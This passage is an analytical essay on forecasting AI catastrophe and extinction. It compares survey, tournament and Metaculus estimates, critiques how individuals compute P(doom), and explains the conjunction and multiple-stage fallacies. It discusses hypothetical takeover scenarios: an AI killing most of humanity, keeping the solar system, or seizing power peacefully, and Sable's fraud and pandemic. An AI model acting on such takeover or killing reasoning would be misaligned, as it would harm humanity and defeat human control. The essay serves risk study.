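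Other experts use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. In June 2026, researchers at MIT published a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In the survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The tournament's threshold for deaths is about 820 times higher, so COVID-19, which would easily count as a catastrophe in the survey, would fall far short of it.

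Forecasts of literal extinction come mostly from individuals. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, which would exclude outcomes with survivors. Axios, however, reported it as a broader estimate.

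The forecasting website Metaculus has asked whether an AI failure will reduce the population by more than 95% by 2100. This question fits the survivor scenario best because its threshold lies between mass death and extinction. In figures that the institute and Hadshar collected after the tournament, Metaculus users gave a 1.9% chance of a reduction that large, and a 3.99% chance of one of more than 10%. They apparently thought that if AI killed more than 10% of people, it was almost as likely as not to kill more than 95%. These figures are several years old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they are a poor guide to what forecasters think now.

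### One case under every definition

Suppose an AI attacks in 2040 and about 99.5% of humanity dies within two years, reducing the population from 8.2 billion to 40 million. The survivors have enough land, their numbers grow by 1% a year, and the AI keeps the rest of the solar system forever. The table shows how each question would resolve in this scenario and in one where an AI takes all power in 2040 without killing anyone.

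| Question | Published forecast | 40 million survivors | Peaceful takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die within five years, by 2100 (tournament) | 2.13% superforecasters, 12% experts | Yes | No |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 (tournament) | 0.38% superforecasters, 3% experts | No | No |
| Over 60% die within five years, by 2100 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 1% skeptics, 32% concerned | Yes | No |
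| Extinction or million-year collapse (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.12% skeptics, 20% concerned | No | No |
| Population falls by over 95%, by 2100 (Metaculus) | 1.9% | Yes | No |
| AI catastrophe by 2050, assuming the 10% threshold (expert panel) | 2% | Yes | No |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 (Samotsvety) | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction or extreme disempowerment (researchers, 2024) | 10% | Probably | Probably |
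| Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 (MIT) | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | No, too late | No, too late |
| Destruction of humanity's long-term potential by 2120 (Ord) | 10% | Disputed | Disputed |

A population of 40 million is well above the tournament's threshold for extinction, which is 5,000 people. It is also above the adversarial collaboration's population threshold for a collapse, which is 1 million, so whether the outcome counts as a collapse there depends on economic output. Forty million people would have to produce $25,000 each to reach $1 trillion, and farmers with salvaged tools might produce far less. World output could therefore stay below $1 trillion for generations. But to count as a collapse, it would need to stay there for a million years, and once the population had regrown to 8.2 billion, $122 per person would be enough to reach $1 trillion.

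The answer could change if the AI stopped the survivors from recovering. Forty million subsistence farmers might then produce less than $1 trillion a year for a million years. Whether this counts as a collapse depends on whether "global GDP" includes the AI's factories. If it does, and the AI builds a huge economy in space, the outcome would not count as a collapse, even if the survivors were ploughing with oxen.

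The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose an AI caused the population to shrink by 2% a year, mainly by preventing births. The population would drop from 8.2 billion to 40 million in about 265 years, but it would never meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe because it would fall by less than 10% in any five years. It would not meet the Metaculus threshold either, because more than a billion people would still be alive in 2100.

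A peaceful takeover clearly counts only under the Samotsvety question. Someone who thought takeover almost certain but expected the AI to be gentle could give very low answers to nearly every other question in the table. Ryan Greenblatt's view is closer to the middle, since he expects about half of humanity to die on average if misaligned AIs take over. Separate estimates of the chance of takeover and the deaths given takeover would describe such a view better than a single P(doom).

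### Who would check the answers?

Forecasters normally learn from their mistakes because questions resolve and somebody compares their answers with what happened. Nobody could do this after extinction. In the survivor scenario, 40 million people would know the answer, but they probably wouldn't check old forecasts. A forecaster who gives the catastrophe a 0% chance is therefore unlikely to lose a prize or reputation if it happens, while one who says 30% will look foolish for the rest of the century if it doesn't.

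The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions with long deadlines, so that the institute could reward forecasters without waiting until 2100. Forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored well if they were right. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave AI catastrophe a 3% chance and extinction a 0.24% chance, much lower than the other experts' forecasts.

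But reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other people's forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. People who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This lowered their scores, but they could still be right about AI.

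Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose that someone trusts the superforecasters and the AI experts equally, and that 2030 ends without an AI catastrophe. The superforecasters had given this a slightly higher probability, so the evidence favours them by a factor of

(1 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.0035) ≈ 1.003

and trust in them should rise from 50% to about 50.1%. If there is still no catastrophe by 2100, the factor is (1 − 0.0213) ÷ (1 − 0.12) ≈ 1.11, and trust rises to only about 53%. A catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of more than five, but that would be a terrible way to settle the argument.

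The remaining option is to compare the groups' accuracy on questions that have already resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The superforecasters badly underestimated AI. They gave it a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

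The errors about AI progress are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' original 0.38%, which rested partly on doubts about how soon AI would become powerful. But they are a weaker reason to distrust the 1% that the superforecasters gave when they assumed AI could replace human labour by 2070. That estimate depends more on what such an AI would do, and an AI winning an Olympiad medal is little evidence about whether it would seek out and kill people in remote places such as the Sahara.

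Using AI models instead of human forecasters would leave the same gap. In September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of catastrophes. The institute says the best models now approach the accuracy of superforecasters, but researchers can measure that accuracy only on questions that have resolved, none of which was about the end of the world.

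The wording of a question can affect the forecast more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The versions differed in whether people answered in percentages or odds, and in the example probabilities they saw first.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on these probabilities because no validated method produces them. They are right that 0.38% looks far more precise than it is. Narayanan still advises the institute's expert panel, since he objects to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were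 both "too damn high", so the exact number hardly mattered for policy.

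## What does a detailed story do to a probability estimate?

People's estimates of P(doom) are so far apart that comparing them rarely changes anyone's mind. According to Axios, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says any estimate is a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People who disagree this much often argue by telling stories instead, with one describing how an AI could kill everyone and the other explaining where the killing would stop.

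Some stories are meant only to prove that a catastrophe is possible. If a sceptic claims that an AI could never kill billions of people without destroying itself, a single possible sequence of events refutes the claim, however unlikely it is. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin left nanotechnology and superintelligence out of his scenario because many readers doubt that they are possible. Stories of this kind should have as few doubtful steps as possible, so including a move to the asteroid belt only weakens them, because a sceptic can reject that step without conceding anything about the killing.

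Someone who gives a small probability of doom, such as 1%, may also be basing it on a single story, such as one with a war, a plague and an AI that leaves for the asteroids. But a probability of doom should cover every way it could happen, including ways nobody has thought of.

Other people use the survivors to argue that extinction is much less likely than catastrophe. They can cite Michael Vermeer in *Scientific American* or the forecaster quoted in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, who both thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. This argument requires some people to survive, but it doesn't require the AI to leave the Earth. It also gives no reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely, since someone who was almost certain that AI would kill 90% of humanity could accept it.

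### A chain of invented numbers

Suppose that somebody gives the following probabilities, each of which assumes that the steps above it have happened. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | 5% | 5% |
| It kills most people | 40% | 2% |
| Some people survive | 50% | 1% |
| The AI moves to the asteroid belt and leaves them alone | 10% | 0.1% |

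If someone estimates a 5% chance of AI takeover, a 2% chance of mass death and a 1% chance of extinction, the chance of a mass killing with survivors is 1%. Adding the asteroid belt to the story reduces it to 0.1%. This person could honestly give any of the first three figures as their P(doom), depending on what they mean by "doom".

Now suppose that a critic proves that nobody can ever build a self-sufficient factory on an asteroid. The AIs that would have left now stay on Earth, and the chance of a takeover is still 5%. Even if the critic showed that the whole sequence was impossible from the start, and the other possibilities kept their relative sizes, the chance of a takeover would be

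4.9 ÷ 99.9 ≈ 4.9%

So refuting the asteroid story lowers the estimate by about a tenth of a percentage point. To lower it much further, a critic has to dispute a step that many bad outcomes share. For example, good evidence that a takeover is half as likely as assumed would halve every figure in the last column. Likewise, someone who makes a convincing case for mining asteroids has not shown that an AI would take over.

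### What do people with low estimates expect?

In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) addressed EA Forum readers who put the chance of doom at about 1% to 10% once someone has built AI with general abilities like a human's. He asked them what would happen in the other 90% to 99% of cases. He also wanted detailed stories about how things go right, since there were already plenty about how they go wrong.

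No respondent described an AI that kills most of humanity and moves to the asteroid belt. Most expected either that no such attack would happen or that people would defeat it. The closest answer came from Sam Battis, who suggested that an AI might keep some people alive because it valued ecosystems or found humans cheaper than machines for some tasks. That is almost the opposite of leaving people behind, because the AI has a use for them.

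Several of the low estimates also depended on a narrow definition. Matthew Barnett gave a single-digit chance that AIs suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone, but a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The single-digit figure excludes the future he thought most likely, in which governments regulate AI heavily, people retire on generous welfare payments, and competition gradually gives AIs effective control of the world.

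Another participant, yefreitor, expected most people to survive, at least in the short term, but to permanently lose the chance to steer civilisation. Colbourn, who had asked the question, replied that by doom he meant that no humans were left, but he did not keep to that definition. When somebody else suggested that an AI might keep humans alive as people keep pets, he called it basically an existential catastrophe by other means.

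A user called titotal listed eight ways to avoid doom, some of which could involve "large amounts of collateral damage". In one, AIs rebel even though they cannot win, and a few high-profile disasters lead the world to ban the technology. If such a disaster killed a billion people, a low estimate of catastrophe would have been badly wrong even though titotal's low estimate of doom was right.

### How Robins got 2.76%

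Robins gives a much more precise figure, a 2.76% chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040. He started with eleven claims that the debate host Liron Shapira had collected, nearly all of which would prevent doom if true. He gave, for example, a 15% chance that AI able to outperform people at all significant mental tasks would not arrive by 2040, and a 50% chance that the most powerful AI would not try to conquer the universe. Working through the list gave him 30.63%.

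He then reduced this three times. He multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were much less worried than he was, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials behaved as if the risk were manageable:

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0276

The three adjustments multiply to 0.09, so, as one commenter noticed, the answer could never exceed 9%, even if Robins had started out certain of doom. This is because he calls the adjustments Bayes factors but multiplies the probability by them. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. His starting odds were 0.3063 ÷ 0.6937 ≈ 0.44, and multiplying them by 0.09 gives odds of 0.04, or a probability of about 3.8%. The correction makes little difference at his starting point, but someone who started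 at 99% would end at 90% instead of 8.9%.

The choice of adjustments makes more difference. A commenter who works in government thought Robins greatly overestimated how much top officials know about new risks, and so would have ignored their apparent calm. Without the third adjustment, the corrected figure would be about 6.2%.

It is also unclear what the 2.76% includes. Robins describes it as the chance that "you and everybody you love will be dead", but if each claim is a separate way to escape, the chain in which a misaligned AI ruins humanity has a probability of only about 18.5%. The remaining 12 percentage points of his original 30.63% apparently come from futures in which people control the AI but things still go badly, perhaps because a dictator controls it. Many people could be alive in those futures.

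His superforecaster adjustment also mixes definitions. It relies on the sceptics' 0.12%, which covers only extinction or a million-year collapse, though over a longer period, to 2100 instead of 2040. Peter Wildeford, who took part in that study, commented that his own P(doom) was 20% to 30% but that he put literal extinction below 5%. He remembered the study's question as covering only literal extinction, and another reader pointed out that it had included collapse. Lukas Finnveden added that if a misaligned AI does cause doom, he thinks it is more likely to seize all power and keep over a million people alive than to cause extinction.

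Robins describes a scenario close to the asteroid story in a passage about the Ming dynasty. In the early fifteenth century, China sent a huge fleet as far as Africa and could probably have conquered large territories, but the Hongxi Emperor stopped the voyages. Robins imagines a "Hongxi AGI" that takes an island, a planet or a solar system and leaves the rest of the universe alone. He gives an 8% chance to AI that is misaligned but doesn't want to expand. If the AI took only the asteroid belt, the outcome would match the end of the survivor story, but without the massacre, and Robins counts it as a way to avoid doom. He doubts it is likely, since even an AI that wanted to sit in a cave and think would have a reason to remove anyone who might disturb it.

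### Why can a longer story seem more likely?

Adding a condition to a story can never make it more probable. If A and B are two events, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. People often judge otherwise, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a paper from 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether professional forecasters make it. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations.

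| Event in 1983 | Without the added cause | With the added cause |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (added: invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (added: dramatic price rise) | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (added: earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, and the flood estimates come from a separate study of 245 Canadian students. Adding an invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, even though it excluded suspensions of relations with any other cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion, and that high probability raises the estimate for the two together.

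Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The group that read only about diplomatic relations may have guessed too low because they didn't think of Poland, a real danger that the longer story brought to mind. But some people make the mistake of rating the longer version more likely even when they see both. When 115 students had to choose whether a man in a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second. When the researchers made the man over 55 a different man from the one who had the heart attack, so that age no longer helped to explain it, only 29% made the mistake.

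A motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings. Half saw "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and the other half saw a version that added a motive, which was to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second, even though the second version excludes killings for any other reason.

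The survivor scenario is full of causes and motives like these. "An AI kills most people because they might build a rival, then moves to the asteroid belt because the gravity there is weak" is less likely than "An AI kills most people", but it may seem more believable because it gives a reason for every event. The experiments don't show how large this effect would be for stories about AI, but they show that forecasting experience doesn't always prevent it.

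### Listing more possibilities

A related mistake involves dividing an event into kinds instead of adding conditions. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. People tend to think death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident is likelier than death from "an accident", though both descriptions cover the same deaths. In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

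P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is how strongly the evidence seems to support a description. Listing the kinds of A brings more of them to mind and usually raises s(A), so A seems more likely. Listing the kinds of B makes A seem less likely.

In another invented example, "AI kills most people" has a support of 1 and "it does not" has a support of 9. The judged probability is 10%, but it can change without any new evidence. If someone lists nuclear war, a pandemic and a war between AIs, and each seems to have a support of 0.6, their total support is 1.8 and the probability rises to about 17%. If someone instead lists enough ways for things to go well to raise the support for "it does not" to 14, the probability falls to about 7%.

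Yudkowsky's question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, on the prediction-market website Manifold, lets people bet on why things went well, if they do. He wrote 15 possible reasons, from training an AI to be kind to discovering a safer kind of AI, and warned that being able to think of 15 stories did not make a good outcome more likely. His definition of "okay" requires that people alive today don't suffer death or any other awful fate, so the survivor scenario would not qualify.

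A list of reasons why some people might survive an attack could mislead in the same way. Isolated islands, submarines, an AI's slight kindness, trade with aliens or a mechanical breakdown could each leave survivors, but listing them together can make survival seem likelier than the evidence warrants. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of lowering an estimate with a long chain of steps. If somebody puts five separate routes to survival at 3% each when the true chance of each is 1%, the total rises from about 5% to about 15%.

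*Support Theory* reports that the distortion is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. The invented chain is also easier to follow as frequencies. Out of 1,000 possible futures, an AI takes over in 50, kills most people in 20 of those, and leaves survivors in 10 of those 20. In one of those 10, it moves to the asteroid belt. With these counts in view, it is hard to believe that the asteroid story is more common than a takeover.

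### Can too many steps make anything look impossible?

Someone who knows about the conjunction fallacy can easily make the opposite mistake and estimate too low a probability. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticises people who divide an event into many stages, assign each a probability and multiply them to get a very small number. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the chance of passing all six about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

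Yudkowsky thinks the most important mistake is to forget that the probability of each stage should assume the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has passed four difficult stages is probably stronger than people thought, so he is more likely to pass the fifth. Even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much the earlier successes would change their minds.

This matters for the survivor story because the same attitude could lead an AI to stop killing and later to leave people alone. Suppose each has a 30% chance. If they were independent, both would happen in 9% of cases. But suppose 30% of AIs care slightly about people, and each step has a 90% chance with such an AI and only about a 4% chance with any other. Each step still has a 30% chance overall, but both now happen in

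0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.04² ≈ 24%

of cases. Multiplying 30% by 30% would make the outcome look less than half as likely as it is.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. An AI doesn't need nuclear weapons if it can use a disease instead, and it needs neither if people obey it.

The last problem is that people avoid probabilities close to 100%. Suppose an argument has eight steps, each with a 97% chance, so that the chance of all eight happening is 78%. If a cautious reader gives each step 85%, the result drops to 27%, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. A person who wants a low answer can also add more steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that such arguments may be especially persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy, since they have learned to distrust long stories.

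In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk, defended the method of estimating a probability step by step after Yudkowsky called one of his estimates "absolutely ridiculous". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He agreed that people can misuse the method but said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add obstacles. He admitted that his first version gave too much weight to miscellaneous "other" failures, which added up to 75%, and said he had later corrected this. Other people could find the problem because he had written down every step.

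Kaufman also points out that businesses successfully use such chains to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. One of Yudkowsky's readers recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. These are better tests of the method than one surprising election, but a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers, while there has been no AI takeover to check estimates against.

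The result also depends on which outcome is broken into steps, since the same method can make either doom or safety look unlikely. In Colbourn's discussion, Joshua Blake argued that doom is unlikely because it needs several hypotheses to be true. David Johnston instead listed what has to go right: people keep investing in control (99%), no sudden change makes AI uncontrollable (65%), and politics produces a good outcome (70%). These multiply to 45%, which seems to leave 55% for everything else. Johnston warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously and added that things could also go well in other ways.

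The exact survivor story requires the AI to kill most people, leave some alive and go to the asteroid belt. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps gives the probability of that story, provided each is conditional on the steps before it. It is a mistake to call the result P(doom), because it covers only this one story.

### Scenarios as tools and as persuasion

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. For example, if the asteroid story has a 0.1% chance, a takeover must have at least that chance, though it could have a far higher one.

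A concrete story can also reveal disagreements that a probability alone would not. Colbourn asked what Barnett expected and learned that Barnett's low estimate went with a future in which AIs control the world. *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Any disaster would happen in some particular way, so it is reasonable to ask what that might look like.

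A vivid story is dangerous when it replaces the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman noted that a story makes it easy to follow a plan through a series of likely steps to success. The plan could also fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to deserve its own story, but together they might make failure just as likely as success. A reader who follows Sable through theft, fraud and a pandemic may not stop to add up all the times a bug, a suspicious technician or a rival AI could have ended the plan. Hopeful stories in which governments pass the right law at the right time can mislead readers in the same way.

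It would help people to estimate the chance of takeover and mass death before hearing any story, and then to revise the estimate only for a stated reason. It makes sense to raise it if the story describes a route they hadn't thought of, but not just because the ending has become easier to picture.

*AI 2027* can also be checked against events, because readers can compare its early chapters with what happened as the dates it gives pass. A good match would be evidence for its assumptions about how fast AI improves, and could indirectly raise the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to a theory that predicts fast progress and 80% to one that predicts slow progress. The reader thinks AI would kill most people in 10% of fast futures and 2% of slow ones, or 3.6% overall. If the early chapters come true, and this was four times as likely under the fast theory, the two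 theories become equally likely and the overall figure rises to 6%.

The rise comes entirely from the change in expected speed. The 10% and the 2% stay the same because the early chapters contain no evidence about whether a powerful AI would kill people. The story's two endings follow the same events until the committee's vote in October 2027, so even if every prediction up to that vote came true, it would be equally good evidence for both.
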